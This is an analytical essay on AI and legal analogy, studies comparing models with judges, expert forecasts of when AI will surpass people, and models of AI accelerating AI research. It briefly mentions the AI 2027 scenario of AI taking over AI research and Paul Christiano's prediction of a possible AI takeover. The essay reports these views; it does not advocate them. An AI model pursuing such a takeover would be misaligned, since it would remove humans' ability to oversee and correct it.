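In *Of Artificial Intelligence and Legal Reasoning* (2001), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected to this reliance on a ready-made standard. He accepted that programs like HYPO could find relevant cases, list similarities and differences, and sketch arguments for both sides, but he denied that they could reason by analogy.

His example is an airline that fires a copilot for refusing to fly a plane he believes is unsafe. Employers in the state can normally fire people for any reason, but the courts have made exceptions for employees who refuse to commit a crime or who help the police. The courts have still let employers fire people for reporting a bank's possible violations to a credit bureau. A court would have to decide which of these employees the copilot resembles.

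Sunstein suggests two principles that could settle the copilot's case. One is that an employer may never fire someone for reasonably judging that an action is necessary to save lives. The other is that an employer may always fire someone for refusing a reasonable order that is related to the job and doesn't involve a crime. Both fit all the precedents, but they can lead to opposite results.

Counting similarities can't tell us which precedent is closer, because that depends on which principle we adopt. We have to ask which principle is better. For example, would letting copilots refuse to fly make air travel safer, or would it mostly disrupt flights that were safe anyway? HYPO couldn't answer such questions. Sunstein's answer to whether computers could do legal reasoning was "Not yet", but he allowed that programs might one day propose competing principles and give reasons for preferring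 one.

Sunstein also thought that some precedents leave little to decide. If a court has protected an employee who told the authorities about her employer's drug use, it is hard to think of a principle that would deny protection to one who reported tax fraud. He expected that a program with a full stock of precedents could handle cases like this.

Sunstein's argument is convincing against HYPO but less so against language models. A model can write out both principles for the copilot's case and argue for either, so it can do part of what Sunstein said programs couldn't yet do. That doesn't show it can choose well between them. People don't always choose well either, and Sunstein concedes that judges may not know whether a copilot's veto would improve safety.

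Some legal scholars also reject the idea that a principle has to come first. *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience* argues that people first perceive a similarity, and that their knowledge, training and experience shape what they perceive. If so, a model that has learned from a vast number of rulings might acquire a similar ability without stating a principle. It might also copy lawyers' habits without learning the reasons for them.

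### Can language models weigh distinctions?

In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025), Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, including Ashley, tested whether language models can tell important distinctions from unimportant ones. They generated pairs of trade secret cases with four factors in each, using factors from the same tradition as HYPO, and set three tasks of 253 problems apiece.

In the easiest task, the model had to list all the distinctions between the cases. In the next, it received one distinction and had to say whether a lawyer could emphasize it and whether the other side could downplay it. In the hardest, it had to list every "significant" distinction, meaning one that a lawyer could emphasize and the other side could not downplay.

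The models also received a chart linking factors to broader concerns. In the dough example, the missing secrecy agreement might bear on two concerns: whether the bakery took care to protect the secret and whether the rival knew it was secret. The bakery can downplay the missing agreement because the locked recipe also shows care. The rival can emphasize it because nothing else shows that the rival knew. Under the study's rules, a distinction is not significant if there is even one way to downplay it, so the missing agreement is not a significant distinction.

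The strength of each link can change the answer. Suppose locking up the recipe is only weak evidence of care, while telling outsiders is strong evidence of carelessness. The rules then block the support from the locked recipe, so the bakery can no longer downplay the missing agreement, which becomes significant.

| Model | Listing all distinctions | Assessing one distinction | Listing the significant ones |
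|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92.1% | Under 34% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 100% | 78.7% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 64.8% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 100% | 30.0% | 0% |

Some of the drop in the last column comes from strict scoring, which gave no credit for a list with even one mistake. If a model assesses each distinction correctly 78.7% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all four right in a four-distinction problem about 38% of the time. Qwen3 with reasoning scored close to this. But the same calculation gives about 72% for GPT-5, more than twice its actual score. The comparison is rough because the problems differed between tasks, but it suggests that GPT-5 had trouble combining several assessments that it could make one at a time.

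One model's written reasoning shows that it wrongly classified a distinction as significant because it missed a fact in the precedent that supported the same legal issue in a different way.

The study's title refers to its finding that models wrote more when they were wrong. When assessing a single distinction, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens for wrong answers and 3,081 for right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may get stuck in unproductive loops. A simpler explanation is that harder problems take longer and lead to more mistakes. Reasoning at length greatly improved Qwen3's performance.

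Zhang and colleagues did not compare the models with lawyers, so the study did not measure whether people have an advantage. People might also find the hardest task difficult, because they can consider only a few interacting variables at once. A conventional program would solve it easily, since the researchers used one to produce the correct answers.

The study also took those answers from its formal rules rather than from court decisions. In the dough example, many lawyers might think the missing agreement was decisive, even though the bakery could point to its locks. A model that agreed with them would be marked wrong. Because the rules and the chart already settled what was relevant, the study didn't test the value judgment that Sunstein considered essential.

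### GPT-4o and GPT-5 against federal judges

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) compared GPT-4o with human judges by repeating an earlier experiment in which 31 US federal judges were given a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The case had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent.

Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. Students had responded to the same case similarly, whereas sympathy influenced the judges and precedent did not. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting GPT-4o to decide more like a judge, but none worked. They call the model "a formalist judge", meaning one who applies the law strictly and ignores everything else.

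The model followed precedent better than the judges did, but following precedent may not be the right test. A Washington Post column, excerpted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, points out that the result could show either the judges' fallibility or their superior wisdom. A judge moved by a defendant's circumstances may have noticed something earlier courts never considered. The same judge may also favour likeable people, which is unfair to everyone else. The experiment can't show which happened.

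The number of judges was also small. If they were spread evenly over the four versions, only about eight judged each one, and two of them voting differently would have changed its result by 25 percentage points. GPT-4o dates from 2024.

Posner and Saran followed with a larger study, *Silicon Formalism*, which compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* describes the study's case, in which a passenger is hurt in a car accident while riding with a friend. Versions of the case differed in where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law took the form of a rule or a standard. A speed limit of 60 is a rule, while a duty to drive safely is a standard, because someone has to judge what counts as safe.

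According to the blog, GPT-5 was right every time and the judges made some errors, which is strong evidence that GPT-5 applied the law more uniformly than they did. The right answer is fairly clear under a rule, but reasonable judges can disagree under a standard, so a perfect score there partly reflects the views of whoever decided which answers were correct.

In a lecture covered in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said that models were unlikely to replace human judges anytime soon. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue that models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers at all. However, their paper is mainly about using models to interpret the words of contracts and statutes, which is a different task from comparing cases.

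### Better than people by what standard?

The letter-string puzzles had answers that most people accepted. When experts disagree about the answer, we have to specify how to score the answers before we can claim that a machine is better or worse than the experts.

One way to score a machine's judgments is by how often it agrees with courts. This is easy to measure, but it can reward a machine for being predictable. Suppose 60% of judges would rule for the bakery and 40% for its rival. A program that always rules for the bakery will agree with a randomly chosen judge 60% of the time, while two randomly chosen judges will agree with each other only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The program therefore scores higher than the judges without comparing any cases. Courts also overturn their own precedents, so a machine that disagreed with a court may have been right.

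Another option is consistency, which means giving the same answer whenever the relevant facts are the same. Machines have an advantage here because they don't get tired or come to like a defendant. But they are not automatically consistent, since GPT-4's choice between two stories once depended partly on which came first. A machine can also consistently apply a principle that many people reject.

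*The AI's Philosophy of Contract* shows how far models can differ on such principles. It tested five AI systems on an old question in contract law. Suppose a seller has promised a machine to one buyer for $100,000, and another buyer then offers $150,000. The first buyer would have gained $20,000 from the deal. If the seller breaks the contract and pays the first buyer $20,000 in compensation, the seller is still $30,000 better off and the first buyer has lost nothing. Some scholars think the seller should do this, and others think people should keep their promises.

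When the models weren't told to answer as attorneys, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time, Gemini Pro 71.3% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. GPT-5 and Claude were both very consistent, but they nearly always gave opposite advice. These models can answer questions of value, which HYPO could not do. But because their answers differ so much, there is no single AI answer to compare with that of lawyers, who are also divided.

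A third option is to score the reasons instead of the verdict. This fits the way lawyers work, since they often have to argue for whichever side hires them. Ashley and Rissland designed HYPO to produce arguments for both sides because they thought such disputes seldom have one right answer. But raters may reward language models for their fluent writing rather than for sound reasoning.

A fairer test could borrow HYPO's format. Lawyers and models would get the same undecided dispute and precedents, and each would argue both sides. Experienced judges would then rate the arguments without knowing who wrote them, after checking that each argument described its precedents accurately. Judges with different values would disagree about who should win, but they might still agree about which precedent each side should have cited and which distinctions it should have raised. None of the experiments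 described here worked this way, so they don't show whether people are still better than AI at judging which similarities matter in law.

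## When forecasters expect AI to surpass people

The claim that AI will surpass people in every respect within a century sets a deadline of 2126. Hardly anyone has asked forecasters about that year, or about "every respect". Researchers have asked them about narrower thresholds, and the usual answers are dates before 2126, some of them nearly a century earlier.

### What counts as surpassing people

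The broadest thresholds come from surveys of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour means that for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts tells respondents to consider what is feasible, not what employers adopt, and to ignore aspects of a job for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury.

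Both thresholds include physical work, so machines would have to lay bricks and look after toddlers better than people do, and for less money. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, leaves such work out of its definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI could meet it even if the top 10% of lawyers still outperformed that AI and no robot could install a kitchen.

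Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, defines AI milestones by lists of tests. To count as "weakly general AI", a single system has to pass as human in a text conversation, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics part of a US college entrance exam, and learn to explore an old video game. To count as the "first general AI system", a single system has to pass a harder conversation test that includes images and sound, answer exam questions in many subjects, solve programming problems, and assemble a model car. A system could pass all these tests without being good at other work, such as practicing law.

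Superintelligence is a higher standard for thinking. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quotes a petition defining superintelligence as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The word "essentially" allows exceptions, and judging which precedent matters could be one. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses a similar threshold, top-expert-dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work.

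| Threshold | What it leaves out | Forecast | When forecasters gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | Everything except its four tests | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| First general AI system (Metaculus) | Everything except its four tests | October 2032 | July 2026 |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (AI Futures) | Physical work | 35–65% chance before 2028 | November 2026 |
| AGI (FRI) | Physical work and the best tenth of professionals | 2050, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
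| HLMI (AI Impacts) | Advantages of being human as such | 2042 | December 2024 |
| Full automation of labour (AI Impacts) | The same, and anything nobody does as a job | 2098 | December 2024 |

Single years in the table are median forecasts or the years by which respondents together gave a 50% chance. Harder thresholds don't always have later years. FRI's experts expect AI to beat most professionals at desk work in 2050, eight years after AI Impacts' respondents expect machines to do every task, including physical work such as bricklaying. These forecasts come from different groups of people, which alone should make us wary of quoting any one of these years as "what experts think".

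### AI Impacts' surveys

In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. Assuming science continues undisrupted, they gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047 (Grace, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). For full automation of labour, the corresponding years were 2037 and 2116.

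AI Impacts collected answers for the next edition in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing responses from people it had invited by mistake.

| Answers collected | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
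|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

Over eight years, the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18. But differences of two or three years between editions mean little. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which compares the 2016 answers with a 2019 survey of 296 researchers, gives the date forecast in 2016 as 2058 instead of 2061.

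Nine out of ten people did not respond, so those who did may be unusual. To check this, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the 2016 survey, compares the backgrounds of 406 respondents with those of 399 researchers who hadn't answered. It also cites a survey by Toby Walsh, who asked a broader group nearly the same question. His AI experts gave 2061 and his roboticists 2065. The agreement suggests that the 2016 date did not depend on whom AI Impacts had invited, though both surveys could still be wrong.

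Portfolio reports that the latest sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences and in the journals where AI Impacts finds its respondents. These researchers see new models first, but they also have a financial interest in AI's success.

The answers are also old. People gave them in December 2024, before AI wrote most of Anthropic's code. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of it by November 2026.

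### Two questions, 56 years apart

Respondents in the 2023 survey expected full automation of labour 69 years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and those in the 2024 survey expected it 56 years after. But it should come no later than HLMI, because if machines can do every task in a surgeon's job better and more cheaply than the surgeon, they can presumably do the job.

AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, so the result doesn't mean that anyone contradicted themselves. But it assigned the questions at random, so groups of this size should not disagree by half a century. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large.

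The way AI Impacts asked the questions probably explains part of the difference between the HLMI and full automation forecasts. Only the HLMI question asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about full automation, respondents had to give dates for particular occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, and think of one that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of such a job is likely to give a later date. The phrase "every task" in the HLMI question may not make people think of plumbers or priests. Similarly, the answers of Tversky's students depended on which other countries were on the list.

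Another choice of wording affects the dates. AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which the chance will reach 50%, and others for the chance by a given year. In 2016 the second question produced later dates, although the two should be equivalent.

The date for full automation also moves so much between editions because the forecast chance rises slowly from year to year. In the 2023 survey, the combined chance rose from 10% in 2037 to 50% in 2116, or about half a percentage point a year. If respondents had put the chance five points higher throughout, the 50% date would have been about ten years earlier. For HLMI, the chance rose two points a year, so the same change would have moved the date by only two or three years.

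These shifts affect whether the surveys support the claim that AI will surpass people within a century, by 2126. In 2022, respondents gave full automation a 50% chance by 2164, so they thought it less likely than not by 2126. In 2023, the 50% date was 2116, which supports the claim, at least for jobs. The 2098 date supports it by a wider margin of 28 years, but the date moved by 48 years between 2022 and 2023.

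### What a median hides

To hold its forecasters accountable, FRI asks experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public for specific predictions about AI and scores their accuracy over time, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*. In FRI's June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for when was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions.

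The 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. An expert who holds both median views therefore gives AGI a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) of arriving by 2050, so these results don't show that experts expect AGI in 2050.

Even 40% may not be what the typical expert thinks, because different people may have given the two medians. Suppose that the panel has three members:

| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
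|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Ben | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Cleo | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 30% |

The medians in the first two columns match FRI's, but the median chance by 2050 is 30% rather than 40%. The median also doesn't show that Cleo is nearly certain and Ben very doubtful. If Cleo works on these systems every day and Ben has heard the same promises for 40 years, we would learn more from their arguments than from the median.

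The median expert forecast in FRI's panel implies at least an 80% chance that AI will beat most professionals at mental work by 2126, because the chance by then can't be lower than the chance by 2100. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and the events of the autumn.

About 1,800 people had forecast Metaculus's weak threshold and 1,900 its stronger one by 26 July 2026, but their dates have a different weakness. They were forecasting when a company would announce a single system that had passed a particular list of tests. A model might be able to pass for some time before anyone runs a test such as having it explore a 1984 video game.

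### AI Futures changes its dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent in 2027. Many readers took this as a prediction that superintelligence would probably arrive by then. The group later added a note that 2027 had been the single most likely year, but that its members' median estimates were later.

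Suppose someone gives the event a 20% chance in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, with the rest spread over later years or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative chance first passes 50% in 2030. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, suggested treating the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case.

The group then pushed its forecasts to later dates. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model did. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* gives the revised date for superintelligence as 2034.

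The forecast dates moved earlier again in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that the leading company would choose to keep over its human software engineers if it could use only one of them for coding. Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

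Until then, AI Futures had based its forecasts on the length of the coding tasks AI could complete, measured by the time they take a skilled person. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that nobody knows how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can automate the whole job. They now prefer to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They estimate how quickly uplift minus one doubles, then extend the trend until uplift reaches the level an automated coder would provide.

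For example, suppose that AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, that the extra 0.5 doubles every four months, and that an automated coder would make them 9 times as fast. The extra speed has to grow from 0.5 to 8, which takes four doublings, or 16 months. If the target were 33 instead of 9, it would take two more doublings, or another eight months. A large mistake about the target moves the date by less than a year, so the date depends mostly on whether the doubling continues.

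The group made its biggest change to its forecasts on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress, roughly meaning that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

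Their main reason was a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times the historical rate. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a pace that fast by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

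METR said it would not be surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, AI's own contribution would be only about 1.2 times the historical rate, and the case for 2027 would be much weaker. Lifland and colleagues also tried several other methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. These aren't independent confirmations, because most of them extend the same recent trends, partly using what the companies report about themselves.

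People may still be better than AI at judging which research ideas are worth pursuing, a skill AI researchers call research taste. Lawyers need similar judgment to decide which distinctions matter. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. It also says that, by a tentative extrapolation, AI will be able to automate months-long AI research projects in mid-2028, a little later than the date AI Futures gives for replacing the researchers altogether.

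In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer Zvi accepts that progress has sped up but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility.

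Assuming no slowdown also raises the odds. If the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 is 60% without a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, the overall chance is 0.75 × 60% = 45%. AI Futures campaigns for such a slowdown, which would delay the advances it forecasts.

### What people said in the autumn of 2026

Many people who expect superintelligence soon have something to gain from saying so. *2027*, by The Random Archivist, quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who said on 14 October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is when AI helps to build better AI. Two weeks later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that he expected this to speed up the company's work further over the next twelve months. Both men were promoting Google's products, and neither said when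 AI would surpass people.

Anthropic similarly said in the filing for its stock market listing, quoted by Zvi in *AI #193*, that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. A company can be sued over false statements in such a filing, which is a reason to take the warning seriously. But the prospect of rapid progress could also attract investors, and the company commits to very little by saying "may".

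Others who gave early dates had no company to promote. In October, Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, said at an NDTV summit that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away. He also called AI's abilities "spiky", with superhuman mathematics alongside lapses of common sense. Zvi reports that in November the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicted very rapid progress and a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months. Both men worry about what such systems might do, and Christiano wants companies to pause. An early date strengthens the case for a pause, but he may well want one because he believes the date.

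Sceptics have been less specific about dates. Melanie Mitchell, who co-created Copycat, told CBS News in September that today's systems are "nowhere near matching or exceeding the general capabilities of humans". Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said that AI would take years, if not decades, to match people in every area, and that people are still better at multitasking. Neither view conflicts with the claim that AI will surpass people in every respect within a century.

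The proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November came too late to affect any of these forecasts. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, had reported a day earlier that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year. AI Futures had made its big revision ten days before the proof, in response to the METR report. In Zvi's *AI #196*, published on 26 November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reacts with astonishment to the recent run of AI proofs, but that is not a forecast. The proof gives anyone who expected mathematics to be one of the last fields in which AI surpassed people a reason to choose an earlier date, but it gives less reason to those who were waiting for robots to do physical work such as fitting kitchens.

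### How well have such forecasts done?

In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. The same year, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" would more likely than not appear within the twentieth century. He meant a machine that could surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Both predictions were wrong, although both men were far better qualified than most people who make predictions about AI.

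The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists these predictions alongside failed ones by other famous researchers. Marvin Minsky, for instance, said in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The site shows that eminent people can be badly wrong, but not how often, because it includes only predictions that have failed or are still open.

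*How We're Predicting AI* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Over a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. A date in that range is close enough to excite people, but the prediction can't be checked for years. The experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts, and like earlier ones that had already failed.

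Respondents in December 2024 expected HLMI in 18 years, well within that range. But in 2016 the expected wait was 45 years, so the predicted date hasn't simply receded as time passed. The expected wait shortened because AI improved, as it should if forecasters are responding to evidence.

Unlike Simon, recent forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to build a payment-processing website by 2028, which looks cautious now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, also from 2026, FRI says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

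Good benchmark scores don't always lead to the effects forecasters expect. In April, AI Futures judged that events had moved about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*. A critic in Second Thoughts replied that this figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction, while the uplift from AI was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. Revenue at the leading companies was then at 80% of the prediction and has since overtaken it. How accurate the scenario looks therefore depends on whether it is judged by benchmarks, uplift or revenue.

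Forecasts also depend on who makes them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a contest with 421 entrants. The organisers recruited them mainly through posts on X and a newsletter about AI. The entrants tended to be junior, to expect powerful AI fairly soon, and to see a high risk of catastrophe. People who join such a contest already think the subject is important, and people who answer a long survey about AI may similarly have stronger views than those who ignore the invitation.

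AI systems may soon do this forecasting themselves. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, they now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. When FRI tested them about a year earlier, they did much worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else does. "When will AGI arrive, if it arrives before 2100?" is one such question. Neither people nor AI systems have a track record on questions that take a century to resolve.

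A forecast can be wrong by decades and still support the right conclusion about 2126. In 1958, Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took 39. If the 18-year forecast for HLMI were too short by the same factor, machines would do every task better than people in about 2094, still within the century. If the 74-year forecast for full automation of labour were equally wrong, full automation would not come until about 2313.

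## Whether AI could exceed people in every respect

Most thresholds that forecasters use leave something out, so AI could pass them and still be worse than people in some respect. Whether AI could exceed people in every respect depends on what "every respect" includes and on how far ability at one kind of task carries over to others.

### Most thinking, all thinking, or everything

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), quotes definitions by Nick Bostrom and I. J. Good that set different standards for exceeding people. A standard that also included physical work and personal roles would be stricter than either.

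| AI does better than the best people at | Does one exception refute it? | Closest definition |
|---|---|---|
| Most cognitive tasks | No | Bostrom's superintelligence, which greatly exceeds people in "virtually all domains of interest" |
| Every cognitive task | Yes | Good's ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses all of anyone's intellectual activities |
| Everything people do, including physical work and personal roles | Yes | High-level machine intelligence, except that it ignores the advantages of being human |

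Evidence that AI will surpass people at most cognitive tasks doesn't establish that it will surpass them at everything. Suppose we list 100 things people do, and AI has a 99% chance of surpassing people at each one by 2126. If the chances are independent, the chance that it surpasses them at all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If a single underlying ability decides every case, the chance is still 99%. The chance of AI surpassing people at everything therefore depends heavily on whether success at one task, such as mathematics, makes success at another, such as fitting kitchens, more likely.

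The claim could also refer to one machine or to all machines together. The technology writer Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, points out that machines as a class can outrun people, lift more and cut more precisely, but that no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. This distinction makes little difference to someone worried about losing a job, but it matters more to someone who wants to know whether a single mind could be better than ours in every way.

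### Why it might be possible

Brains are physical systems, and they can do everything that people call thinking. No known law of physics restricts that ability to living cells, so a machine with human-level ability is possible. This argument doesn't show that anyone can build one within a century or afford to run it.

Kelly objects that how a mind thinks depends on what it is made of. In theory, any general-purpose computer can imitate any other if it has unlimited time and memory, but real computers have neither. He argues that very human-like thought needs something like human tissue, and that the closer engineers come to making such tissue, the cheaper it is to have a baby instead. He may be right about human-like thought, but AI can surpass people without thinking as they do. Kelly himself mentions that aircraft fly with fixed wings and propellers instead of flapping.

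Machines also have advantages over brains. A company can give a model more chips, run it for months and make thousands of copies of it. In August, Claude had 60 copies of itself check its ideas about the Riemann hypothesis. With copies, a model can work faster and keep at a problem longer, but the copies share the original's weaknesses, so a thousand copies of KataGo would all misjudge the same ring of stones.

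Another argument is that AI has already overtaken people at tasks they expected to stay beyond it for a long time, such as chess and later Go. These examples can mislead, because AI may have solved only the problems that suited it. thezvi accepts that it was reasonable to suspect this of AI's earlier successes in mathematics, but notes that the Riemann hypothesis was the challenge people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. Terence Tao had said just 35 days before the announcement that a proof needed something beyond current AI.

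Still, each of these exceptions had a verifiable result, such as a checkmate or a proof. Nobody can identify a date when AI became better than people at consoling a friend or deciding which precedent matters. The record is good evidence that AI will keep passing tests with clear answers, but much weaker evidence that it will surpass people at other tasks.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI might be able to do the remaining tasks sooner if it can improve itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* traces the company's progress from chatbots that wrote short pieces of code to agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. The last stage, in which models build and train their successors, is dated "20XX?".

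Anthropic and OpenAI have both published measures of how much AI contributes to their work. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* gives Anthropic's coding figures, and Willison (2026) shows OpenAI's chart of what its researchers spend on coding agents. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites the other two measures in the table.

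| Company | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80% in May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much by spring 2026 |
| Anthropic | How often Claude beat researchers at making research decisions | 50% for 2025 models | 64% in April 2026 |
| OpenAI | Share of research computing used by internal coding agents | Level six months earlier | 100 times as large in July 2026 |
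| OpenAI | Daily spending on agents by the median researcher | Near zero in February 2026 | About $600 in late August 2026 |

Most of these figures measure how much the companies use AI, not how much faster they progress as a result. A hundredfold rise could be from 0.01% to 1%, and a researcher who spends $600 a day on agents may get much less than $600 worth of progress. Anthropic itself says that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The comparison of research decisions is more informative because it measures some of the judgment that was supposed to remain a human task.

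Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI's help with research would produce a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI keeps improving faster and faster even if nobody adds researchers or chips. In their model, research leads to more efficient algorithms, which produce a more capable AI from the same computing power. The more capable AI then helps with research. The acceleration sustains itself if

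r × e × c > 1

Here r is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. The factor e measures how much research effort increases as AI becomes more capable, and c measures how much more capable AI becomes as algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1, because efficiency and research effort each seem to have roughly tripled every year. They set c at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. So e has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive.

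They then roughly estimate the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. At 15% a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

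By this estimate, the acceleration was not yet self-sustaining. The fourfold figure is probably too high because it comes from people's impressions of their own productivity, so the true average was probably even further below the threshold. But an average over more than a year hides recent changes, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's co-authors call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

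METR's later estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate doesn't show that the company has crossed the threshold. Anthropic was also adding staff and chips, and the threshold concerns what would happen without those additions.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a related model in which higher economic output also pays for more research, which raises output again. In one simulation, AI fully automates software research and 5% of research in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Real growth can't be infinite, so the result means only that nothing in the model is strong enough to stop the acceleration.

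Bottlenecks could slow AI progress. Suppose that training a model costs 100 units, half for each of two processes, and AI makes one process a hundred times cheaper. The total falls only to 50.5 units. To reduce it much further, AI has to improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues also cite evidence that some better algorithms help only with more computing power, so a shortage of chips could hold back even an excellent automated researcher.

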